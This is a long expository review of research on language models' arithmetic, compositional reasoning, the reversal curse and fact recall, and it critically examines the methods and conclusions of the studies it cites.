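Some networks begin to generalise only long after they have memorised their training data, as Nanda's modular addition network did. Dziri and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 would do the same by training it far past the point where its accuracy levelled off. They spent $50,000 on training without written steps and $40,000 on training with them, but performance on larger problems didn't improve.

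The high scores within the trained sizes are not very impressive, because training used about 80% of all possible pairs and so nearly every test question had close neighbours in the training data. The failure on larger sizes is good evidence that GPT-3 hadn't learned a method that works at any length, but weak evidence of why. For example, no answer in the training data had more than six digits, while most products of a four-digit and a three-digit number have seven, so GPT-3 had to write longer answers than any it was trained on, as well as do more steps. Dziri and colleagues also acknowledge that another way of writing out the steps might have worked better.

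### The evidence for pattern matching

Even when the whole answer was wrong, the models often got parts of it right. Dziri and colleagues predicted which parts by calculating how much a few input digits reveal about each digit of the answer:

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about an answer digit Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the input digits X. Relative information gain, (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y), is 1 if those input digits determine the answer digit and 0 if they give no information about it. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. For example, 347 × 288 must end in 6 because 7 × 8 = 56. The first digit also depends heavily on the first digits of the two numbers. The models learned these patterns. Dziri and colleagues describe them as shortcuts that give a false impression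 of reasoning, which seems fair for the first digit. But the rule for the last digit is also the first step of long multiplication, so a model that had learned the whole method would use it too.

Their more direct evidence comes from the fine-tuning data. For each value in a model's written steps, they took the part of the computation graph that led to it and counted how often the same part occurred in training. In both multiplication and the list task, parts from correctly answered questions had occurred significantly more often than parts from wrongly answered ones.

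This fits pattern matching, but small computations are both more frequent and easier. For example, 7 × 9 appears in many more training problems than the whole of 7 × 49 does, and it takes less work. Dziri and colleagues compared parts of equal depth, which helps, but such parts can still differ in their digits and carries. The way they counted is also a problem. They checked how often the partial computations in the model's own steps appeared in the training data, which contained only correct ones. If a model writes 7 × 9 = 62, that computation presumably has a count of zero. Wrong answers would then have lower counts on average even if frequency had no effect on accuracy.

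*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) tested the effect of frequency in a way that avoids the counting problem. Sato asked seven sizes of Qwen2.5 for every product up to 99 × 99 and counted how often each multiplication appears in the C4 corpus. The correlation between this count and a correct answer was 0.27 for the smallest model (half a billion parameters) and 0.04 for the largest (72 billion). Sato infers that larger models rely less on memorised answers and more on a procedure.

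Part of that fall occurs because the largest model made so few errors, only 141 in 9,801 questions. Even if those had been the 141 rarest questions, the correlation could not have been much above 0.2. The smallest model got 45% wrong, so its correlation could have been almost 0.9. The observed correlations are therefore roughly a fifth of the maximum for the largest model and a third for the smallest, which is a much smaller difference than the one between 0.04 and 0.27.

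The errors are better evidence for Sato's conclusion. As the models grew, the share of wrong answers that were off by a multiple of 10, up to 100, rose from 58% to 90%. For example, the 32-billion-parameter version answered 1,006 for 34 × 29, when the correct answer is 986. Someone who made a mistake with a carry might give the same answer. Carries also affected accuracy more in larger models, as we would expect if those models were calculating.

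Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, found a different pattern in the small model Qwen3.5-2B. When it got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for random errors. The model seems to have worked out part of the answer. Small models from Meta and Google didn't show this pattern, so it may be specific to Qwen.

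### A stricter definition

"Pattern matching" can describe almost any kind of learning, which makes the conclusion of *Faith and Fate* hard to test. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise definition based on substitution. Suppose a task turns three letters into a number, and a learner sees that ABE and CDE both give 7, while ABF and CDF both give 2. The learner could infer that AB and CD are interchangeable, because they gave the same result in two contexts, E and F. If ABG gives 9, it can then predict that CDG also gives 9, without knowing why. Chang and colleagues count a correct answer as pattern matching if a chain of such substitutions connects the new input to one in the training data. They call the set of inputs reachable this way the coverage of the data.

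The researchers trained small models with GPT-2's design on artificial tasks of this kind. In the simplest task, a random table turned the first two symbols into a hidden result, and another random table combined that result with the third symbol. The models reached high accuracy sooner and more reliably on inputs with more supporting contexts. On inputs outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at about 1 in 50, which is chance for a task with 50 symbols.

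The tables were random, so no entry was easier to work out than any other. This removes the main objection to the frequency evidence in *Faith and Fate*, and the result is good evidence that the amount of support in the training data affects how well a model combines steps. But it doesn't show that GPT-3 did multiplication by substitution. Multiplication has regularities that Chang and colleagues deliberately removed from their tasks. The order of the two numbers doesn't matter, for instance, and the same operations recur in every column. A model that learned to use those regularities could solve problems outside the coverage of its training data.

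Some structures are hard for models even when the data cover them. In one of the tasks, a symbol affected the answer both directly and through the hidden result. The models formed different internal representations of the hidden result depending on that symbol, rather than a single one. Training on written steps reduced the data they needed, but fully solved the problem only when the models saw nearly every combination. Multiplication has a similar structure. In 7 × 49, the 7 affects the answer through both 63 (7 × 9) and 28 (7 × 4).

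### How small errors add up

Dziri and colleagues also argue that long calculations would defeat a model that knew every step, because small errors accumulate. If a task has n steps, each step is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the probability of getting them all right is pⁿ:

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
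| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If accuracy on each step is below 100%, the chance of success approaches zero as the number of steps grows. This doesn't set a fixed limit on what models can do, since cutting the error rate to a tenth allows about ten times as many steps. Dziri and colleagues say that the argument applies to any system that carries out the steps with some chance of error, which would include a person with pencil and paper.

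It is a strong assumption that a model's errors at different steps are independent. Suppose a model gets every step right in 99% of 100-step problems and every step wrong in the other 1%, perhaps because it misread the question. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, and it solves 99% of the problems. If its errors were independent, the same accuracy per step would lead it to solve only about 37%.

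The formula also fails when a model can recover from its mistakes. Dziri and colleagues allow for this in a second version of the argument, for calculations in which each step uses the previous result. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step and c the chance that a wrong value becomes right again at the next. If sₙ is the probability of having the right value after n steps, then

sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

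As n grows, this approaches c / (c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assume that recovery happens only by luck. If ε is 1% and c is 0.01%, long calculations end up right about 1% of the time. But if the model checks its work and corrects half of its remaining errors at each step, c is 50%, and long calculations end up right about 98% of the time.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, work out how much checking can help. In their procedure, a model attempts a step, a check accepts or rejects the result, and the model tries again after a rejection, up to R times. Suppose the check rejects at most a fraction ρ of attempts, and at most a fraction α of the results it accepts are wrong. The probability of finishing N steps with every result correct is then at least

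[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

This holds without assuming that different steps are independent. In their example, which uses invented numbers, a check rejects half of all attempts, 0.02% of accepted results are wrong, and the model has up to 12 tries at each of 100 steps. The model succeeds more than 95.6% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. If all the rejected attempts were wrong, the same model without checks would have less than one chance in 10³⁰ of succeeding.

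Retrying a step can't fix errors that the model's check misses. If each accepted result has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 100 steps are right is about 37%, however many times the model retries. The argument that errors accumulate is therefore most convincing for models that can't find their own mistakes, an assumption that was more reasonable for GPT-3 than it is for a reasoning model.

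Dziri and colleagues also sorted the mistakes in the models' written steps. A local error is a wrong calculation from correct values, and a propagation error is a correct calculation from wrong values. Propagation errors were usually more common, and the researchers infer that the models could do single steps but couldn't plan and combine them. I don't think the count alone supports that conclusion.

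A model that gets the first of ten connected steps wrong makes one local error and nine propagation errors, even if it combines the steps perfectly.

The models also sometimes got the right answer despite mistakes in their written steps. In one test on four-digit by two-digit multiplications, which were outside the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working. Dziri and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had memorised many products during pretraining. It may also have calculated answers partly without using the steps it wrote, in which case those steps are a poor guide to its method.

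### Why ordinary training misses the middle digits

*Faith and Fate* suggests that transformers may be inherently limited on compositional tasks. But a network can also fail because training never finds a solution that it could represent. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) separated these two explanations by training small transformers from scratch on 80,800 multiplications of two four-digit numbers.

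Two models, one with two layers and one with twelve, were trained only on questions and answers, and each got about 1% right. The researchers then trained the two-layer design with a method called implicit chain of thought. The training examples at first included the written steps, and the researchers removed some of these after each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained. This model got 100% of new problems right without writing any steps.

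To find out what the unsuccessful models were missing, Bai and colleagues looked at how each digit of the answer depends on the digits of the question. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. For column k of the answer:

- column total: tₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁
- digit to write: cₖ = the last digit of tₖ
- carry: rₖ = tₖ divided by 10, rounded down

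For 12 × 34, column 0 (the ones column) is 2 × 4 = 8. Column 1 is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the model should write 0 and carry 1. Column 2 is 1 × 3 plus the carry, which is 4, so the answer is 408. With four-digit numbers, column 3 adds four products to a carry that depends on six other products. The outer digits of the answer are easier because they depend mainly on a few digits at one end of each number.

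The ordinary models learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost digit almost at once, and later the third from the right. They never learned the other four. The successful model multiplied pairs of digits in its first layer, stored the products, and used its second layer to retrieve the ones it needed. There was no sign of this in the ordinary model.

Bai and colleagues then added one training signal to the two-layer model, requiring it to make each column total readable from its internal activity while it learned to predict the answer. It reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing written steps. Even a transformer this small can therefore represent the solution, and the ordinary models failed because of how they were trained.

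This result addresses only part of *Faith and Fate*, where GPT-3 failed mainly on numbers of lengths outside its training data. Bai and colleagues trained and tested on numbers of the same length, so their result doesn't show that the model would have handled five-digit numbers. Ordinary training also doesn't always fail so badly on multiplication. Bai and colleagues cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% after fine-tuning.

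*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes models' difficulty with multiplication to the layout of the problem. When the digits are in a single line, a model has to connect digits that are far apart. In a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and the paper reports that a network with 321 parameters is enough. But the grid supplies part of the method, so results from the two layouts aren't directly comparable.

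A training method can also hide an ability that a model has learned. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models trained on a mixture of multiplications with and without written steps. Models trained with steps in only 10% or 25% of the examples scored about 0% when they always chose the most probable next token. When they chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, some runs scored about as high as the share of examples with steps. Those models had probably learned to multiply with written steps but seldom wrote them. Reinforcement learning raised the score from about 0% to 100%.

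### Multiplication in newer models

Reasoning models have largely overcome the failures on three-digit numbers. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. They scored each answer by roughly the share of significant digits that were right before the first error. On multiplication and other hard calculations, no model without long reasoning scored above 60%. Models did better with a long chain of thought, but they needed between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single difficult calculation. The researchers told these models not to use calculators but couldn't verify that the companies' systems complied, so they treat those scores as upper bounds.

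More recent models do better still. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten models 220 problems that involved multiplying numbers with 2 to 20 digits or adding numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right and made errors only when adding numbers with 300 or 1,000 digits. Five models with public parameters solved 149 to 199 problems and failed mostly because they ran out of tokens. Staying within the token limit is partly an auxiliary demand.

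Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes 400 one-digit multiplications, plus the additions. A model that used this method with 99% accuracy per step and no checking would get the answer right about 2% of the time. The strongest models must therefore make far fewer errors per step, correct most of them, or use a better method.

Newer models still make multiplication errors when they don't write out their reasoning. Sato told GPT-5.2 to answer with only the number, and it got every product up to 126 × 126 right. It then answered 10,314 for 127 × 82, when the correct answer is 10,414.

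Access to tools changes what a multiplication test measures, because the model only has to set up the calculation and report the result. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), which tested addition, accuracy dropped well below 100% on longer numbers for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version's remaining errors came from not running the code or from miscopying the result.

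Mohsenvand also trained a model whose errors don't accumulate, a version of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters. The model reads an image of a sheet of digits, only three cells at a time, and produces a digit, a carry and the next operation. Ordinary computer code lays out the sheet and moves from one set of cells to the next. There are only 2,446 possible inputs, so Mohsenvand could test them all, and the model got every one right. It is therefore exact on numbers of any length, provided that the code is correct. It solved all 220 problems, compared with at most 23 without this training.

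Unusually, a finite test here establishes a claim about infinitely many problems, because each step depends only on the three visible cells. Mohsenvand proved that no finite set of tests could give the same guarantee if a step can also depend on earlier steps, as in a chain of thought. The leading models' perfect scores on 20-digit products are strong evidence of a general method, but they can't rule out errors on longer numbers.

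### Solving every step but not the whole

When a model fails at multiplication, it is hard to tell whether it got a step wrong or couldn't combine the steps. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, tried to separate these causes in harder maths problems. GPT-5.4 wrote a list of intermediate questions for each problem. The researchers tested six other models, with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, on each intermediate question alone. They also tested the models on the full problem under three conditions: with no help, with the list of questions, and with the questions and their correct answers.

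Each model had eight attempts at every intermediate question and every full problem, and passed if it succeeded once. On 33% to 48% of the 354 problems, depending on the model, it could answer every intermediate question but never solved the full problem, even when given all those answers. Wang and colleagues call this the composition gap.

The percentages overstate how often models fail to combine steps. The range fell to 24% to 37% after the researchers removed problems that another model had flagged for likely grading errors. Some of the lists also left out a necessary step. The models were never asked the final step, which combines the earlier answers, as a separate question, because its answer is usually the answer to the whole problem. A model that failed only that step would therefore still count as having solved them all.

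The researchers had examined some of the failures and judged 18 to be genuine. They gave these problems, along with the intermediate answers, to Qwen3-8B, a different model from the one that had failed, and graded the results by hand. Qwen3-8B solved 16 of the 18 at least once. On one of the other two, it answered both intermediate questions correctly in all eight attempts, but failed the full problem all eight times even when given those answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved that problem in six of eight attempts with the same information.

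The researchers kept only problems that an earlier version of Qwen3-8B had failed eight times, although it had answered each intermediate question at least once. Because of this selection, the results don't show how common the gap is in ordinary maths problems, though they do show that it exists and allow comparisons between models.

Repeated attempts alone can create an apparent gap between solving individual steps and combining them. If a model solves each of two independent steps 30% of the time, it has an 89% chance of solving both steps at least once in eight attempts. But a full solution requires solving both in the same attempt, which happens 9% of the time, so the chance of at least one full solution in eight attempts is 53%. Liu and colleagues prove that this gap always occurs when the steps are independent and the model sometimes fails them. Giving the model the intermediate answers,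 as Wang and colleagues did, is a good way to avoid the problem.

Models can also answer a whole question correctly but fail one of its parts. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, gave Google's Gemma 3 pairs of documents and asked questions that needed both. One question was which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The model has to learn from one document that this was Shirley Temple, then find her position in the other. In up to 18% of the questions that Gemma got wrong, it had answered both parts correctly when asked separately. But in up to 33% of the questions that it got right, it had failed to identify the person when asked directly. This figure was highest for questions in Chinese.

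Those correct answers weren't simply guesses. Meng and colleagues had removed questions that the models could answer without both documents, and the document naming the person still strongly influenced Gemma's answers. Gemma apparently used information that it couldn't report when asked for it separately. Asking about each step separately is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether a model can do the whole task, or how it does it.

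## Facts learned in one direction: missing knowledge or failed recall?

A model that learns "A is B" in training often can't answer a question that mentions B and asks for A. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Pfeiffer's son. The effect takes its name from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023).

### Invented people and celebrities' parents

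Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about people who don't exist, so that it couldn't have learned the answers in pretraining. Thirty people always appeared name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another thirty always appeared description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". A third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such sentences can be turned round. The researchers wrote each fact in 30 different ways and then asked new questions about the first two groups:

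| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than reproducing a name. Smaller versions of GPT-3 and a Llama model from Meta also scored close to zero on reversed questions, and a much larger training set didn't help.

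A model could have learned a weak link between a description and a name without ever giving the right answer. To check, the researchers compared how probable the right name and a random name were after a description. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, and in 11 of them the right name was slightly less probable.

In their second experiment, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It gave a parent's name 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it ten times to name a child of each parent, and it named the celebrity at least once for 33% of the pairs. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the pairs included only facts that GPT-4 had already produced in the first direction. GPT-4 may also have learned in fine-tuning to avoid giving out personal information. But Llama-1 models,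 which had no such fine-tuning and played no part in choosing the pairs, were also much better at naming the parent. The researchers call this evidence tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training text.

They interpret the results as a basic failure to generalise. "A is B" implies "B is A", and text that contains one often contains the other, so a good learner would treat "B is A" as more probable after seeing "A is B". As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, swapping A and B isn't always valid. For example, "Daphne Barrington is a director" doesn't tell us whom to name when someone asks for a director. But each description in the first experiment was meant to fit only one person, so the reversed questions were fair.

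### Why word order matters

Next-word prediction offers a simple explanation. When a model trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", it predicts the description from the name and never has to do the reverse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that when a simplified model's training data contains only one direction, the parameters that would hold the reverse link stay at zero.

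Frequency counts can miss this kind of data dependence. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence, regardless of which came first. In the experiment on invented people, the two kinds of question depend on exactly the same training sentences, yet GPT-3 could answer only one kind, and which one depended on the order of the words in those sentences.

The effect occurs in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports that, in controlled experiments, models failed at reversed questions regardless of model or dataset size. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on the same text with the word order reversed, keeping names intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

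Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested more directly what a model has to predict to learn a fact in reverse in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They trained BERT and Google's Gemma 3 on sentences with some words hidden. BERT then correctly answered 86.4% of reversed questions about invented celebrities whose facts had appeared in only one order, and Gemma answered 45.0%. When the researchers never hid the name, so the models never had to predict it from the description, accuracy fell to 0%.

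### The same facts in the prompt

Models can reverse a statement that is in their prompt. When Berglund and colleagues put each fact in the prompt and asked for it in the other direction, almost every size of GPT-3 scored 100%. This test is easy because the model can copy the answer from the prompt.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the test harder by putting all the training sentences about the invented people in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt. The model reversed the facts almost perfectly. When it was instead fine-tuned on the same sentences and tested without them in the prompt, its accuracy was near zero.

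The researchers scored four names for each description and took the most probable as the model's answer, so near-zero accuracy is worse than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come after descriptions in training, whatever the description in the question, because it had learned which names usually appear in that position. The same preference might explain why the right name was slightly less probable than a random one in the earlier experiment, if some of the random names came from the description-first group. In that case, the preference could have hidden a weak link between description and name.

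The prompt had a smaller advantage with made-up comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Fine-tuning alone also did better than chance on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger, consistent set about 110 categories. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts can give a model another way to reach the answer. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles may more easily classify eagles as birds if it has also read that eagles have wings.

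When reversals and other inferences that a model had written from the training data were added to the fine-tuning set, fine-tuned models did about as well as models with the facts in the prompt, and sometimes better. The added text supplies the missing word order, so the result still depends on the data.

Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, but their results and GPT-3's make it hard to attribute the reversal curse to an inability to reason from "A is B" to "B is A". We can't tell from these results whether the reverse link is missing from the model's parameters or stored but hard to use, because a model can read a fact in its prompt in either direction.

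### Stored facts and recalled facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate these two possibilities. The researchers, from Google and the Technion in Israel, took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and used a language model to write ten tasks for each. One fact is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The tasks were of three kinds:

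- **Storage:** The model reads the start of the band's Wikipedia article, which stops just before Paterson's name, and continues it. In a second version, a question about the bassist replaces the unfinished sentence.
- **Recall:** Without the article, the model answers two versions of a direct question, which asks for the bassist, and two of a reversed question, which asks for the band.
- **Recognition:** The model answers the same four questions with four options to choose from.

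Each model did every task eight times and passed if more than half of its answers were right, leaving out any that weren't clearly right or wrong. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either storage task, and as recalled only if it passed all four recall questions. The researchers turned off thinking (writing a chain of thought) for the storage tasks, so that models couldn't work out a fact they hadn't stored, and tested recall with and without it.

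They tested 13 models. These are the results for five of them, as percentages of all the facts:

| Model | Stored | Stored and recalled without thinking | Stored and recalled only with thinking | Stored but not recalled either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
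| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts by this definition. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having stored them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 58% of the stored facts it had failed to recall, and GPT-5 recalled 64%.

Larger versions of Gemma recalled much more of what they had stored. Without thinking, the smallest version recalled about 6% of its stored facts and the largest recalled 47%, so many failures remained. Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more but don't necessarily recall better, because the share of all tested facts that Gemma had stored but couldn't recall grew with its size. But that share was bound to be small for the smallest version, which had stored very little.

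Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to separate common facts from rare ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the stored common facts and 63.3% of the stored rare ones. The researchers infer that rare facts are mainly a problem of recall, contrary to the usual view that models fail to learn them. Most of the rare facts that Gemini 3 Pro missed were ones it had stored. But the 5-point gap in storage looks small partly because both figures are near 100%. Rare facts were 11 times as likely as common ones to be missing from storage (5.5% against 0.5%) and, if stored, 2.4 times as likely not to be recalled.

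Thinking helped more with rare facts, adding 20.1 points to Gemini 3 Pro's recall compared with 11.3 points for common ones.

Reversed questions were harder for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered the direct questions for 82.9% of its stored facts and the reversed questions for 74%. Thinking reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. Even the 9-point gap is much smaller than the one for invented people, probably because the training text contains many of these facts in both orders. A question counts as direct if it follows the order on one Wikipedia page, and the researchers couldn't check the rest of the training text.

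### Could the test overcount stored facts?

A correct continuation of an article doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact, because the article may give enough clues to guess it. In one item, the model must name the institution that received a fossil called "Apex" on loan. The correct answer, the American Museum of Natural History, is an obvious guess. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) describes similar criticisms of earlier fill-in-the-blank tests, where models might have succeeded because a name revealed the answer or they had learned what type of word fit the blank.

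Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers, but they relied on a language model to identify them. Requiring a majority of eight answers to be right removes most lucky guesses, but not a sensible guess that the model makes every time. Their stricter check, which required at least 99% of the answers to be right, has the same limitation. Under that check, nearly all the facts still counted as stored in the leading models.

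Models can also reproduce text they never saw in exactly that form. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists passages that models completed word for word even though the researchers had filtered them out of the training data, including a numbered list of American presidents with their dates in office. Most of the listed passages follow an obvious pattern, such as consecutive dates or letters of the alphabet, so they are easier to continue than a sentence about an obscure bassist. A model that continues the list of presidents may well have learned the dates from other pages, in which case it has stored the facts but not the passage.

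The smallest Gemma passed the storage test on only 14.3% of facts, so a weak model can't guess most of the answers. Stronger models are presumably better at guessing. Running the same test on facts that a model can't have seen, such as events after its training ended, would show how often it can pass by guessing.

The difference between the two pass rules also inflates the gap between storage and recall. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of the two storage tasks 99% of the time but all four recall questions only 66% of the time, even though every task is equally hard. This example exaggerates the effect, because a model that can answer one version of a question can usually answer the other. But GPT-5 recalled 65% of its stored facts by the strict rule and 82.9% if only the direct questions count. So it could give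 roughly half of the facts it failed to recall by the strict rule when asked in the order used on the Wikipedia page.

### Recognising a reversed fact

The storage tasks test only one direction, because the model always produces the fact that comes later in the article. GPT-3 would presumably have passed such a test for Daphne Barrington but failed the reversed question. Calderon and colleagues would count the second result as a failure of recall, whether or not GPT-3 had any link from the film to her name.

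On multiple-choice questions, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues conclude from this that the models have learned the connection in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

An earlier experiment suggests another explanation. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned several models on the same kind of invented people and gave them both open and multiple-choice questions. The results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters are typical. The open scores measure how many of the right answer's words appeared in the response, and guessing on the multiple-choice questions would score 25%:

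| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Name | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description first | Description | 86.1% | 31.4% |

In the second row, the model failed the open question but succeeded when given options, which matches what Calderon and colleagues found. But in the last row, the model could produce the right name from a description, yet barely beat guessing when that name was among the options. If multiple choice simply revealed a stored connection, the model should have done well there too.

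Lin and colleagues found that models usually answer these questions by starting from the names. When the researchers asked models to state the relevant fact before answering, most of the facts they wrote began with a name. A model that learned the facts name first can recall the description for each name in the options and see which one matches the question. A model that learned them description first can't do this, because it can't get from a name to a description. Lin and colleagues also describe the reversal curse as a problem of recall, but by their explanation a model can recognise a reversed fact using only the link it learned in training.

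He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, found that the order of two names could affect a model's answer even when the question included both and the model only had to judge whether a statement was true. OLMo 2 accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. In general, it accepted more facts when the name that was common in its training data came first, and the difference wasn't significant when both names were common. But a tendency to say yes to questions that start with a famous name would produce the same pattern, so it isn't clear that the model had stored the facts in only one direction.

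Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the internal activity of models that had learned to answer reversed questions. If a model stored one fact that it could use in both directions, its activity should be similar whichever way the question was asked. Instead, the activity for a fact and for its reverse was far apart. A simple classifier also often failed to tell such pairs from pairs of different facts, which suggests that the models had stored the two directions separately. The distances were measured on only 20 facts, and the classifier could have missed a more complex relationship. But the result fits the training experiments, in which models learned to produce the name from the description only when training required them to predict names. For facts that a model has seen in only one order, the evidence favours missing knowledge of the reverse over a failure to recall it.

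### How thinking recovers facts

It is less obvious why thinking would help with a question like who played bass in a band, since there is nothing to calculate. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that more tokens allow more computation. On a set of difficult factual questions, the model's accuracy was 20.6% without thinking and 27.9% with its real chain of thought. When they replaced that chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2%. The meaningless text provided most of the gain for a single answer, although real thinking had a clearer advantage when the model had many attempts.

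The second reason is that writing down related facts helps the model find the one it needs. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the tenth king of Nepal wrong without thinking, but gave the right name after listing the kings in order. It also answered correctly with thinking turned off when the prompt included the facts from its own chain of thought, minus any statement that gave away the answer. Meaningless text of similar length didn't help.

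Factual errors in the chain of thought can lead the model to a wrong answer. On the same set of difficult questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact the researchers could check was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably produce both more factual errors and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

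How a model reasons also affects how many facts it can recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't reason as well as they could on factual questions by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve their recall. A better prompt or more training might therefore help GPT-5 recall some of the facts that it had stored but couldn't retrieve.

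Thinking may help with reversed questions much as multiple choice does. Gekhman and colleagues note that chains of thought often list possible answers. A model asked which band Bobby Paterson formed could list several Scottish bands and recall the bassist of each, using only the link from band to bassist. That would explain how GPT-5 nearly closed the gap between direct and reversed questions without storing the facts in both directions.

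## School maths and analogies: changing the wording, the numbers or the rules

Just as researchers test knowledge by asking for a fact in reverse, they test reasoning by altering a problem that a model can solve and checking whether it still succeeds. Some tests change only surface details, such as the names and numbers in a word problem about apples, so the same method still works. Others change a rule, for example by asking for sums in base 9 or by shuffling the alphabet.

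Someone who can solve a maths problem about apples can also solve it when the apples are changed to pears. If a model does much worse with pears, it has probably relied on something it remembers about the original problem. A drop in accuracy after a rule change is harder to interpret. The model may still be applying the usual rule, but the new rule may also take more steps, and people may find it harder too.

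### Fifty versions of each question

GSM8K, a school maths test that OpenAI released in 2021, has about 8,500 problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 the best models scored about 95%, but the problems and their answers had been online for three years, so training on them could have raised the scores.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the test questions into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers. Most of the team worked at Apple. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 new sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models with eight solved examples in the prompt. In a further test, they added a sentence to each question that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. These are the scores of six of the models:

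| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers (average) | With an irrelevant sentence (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

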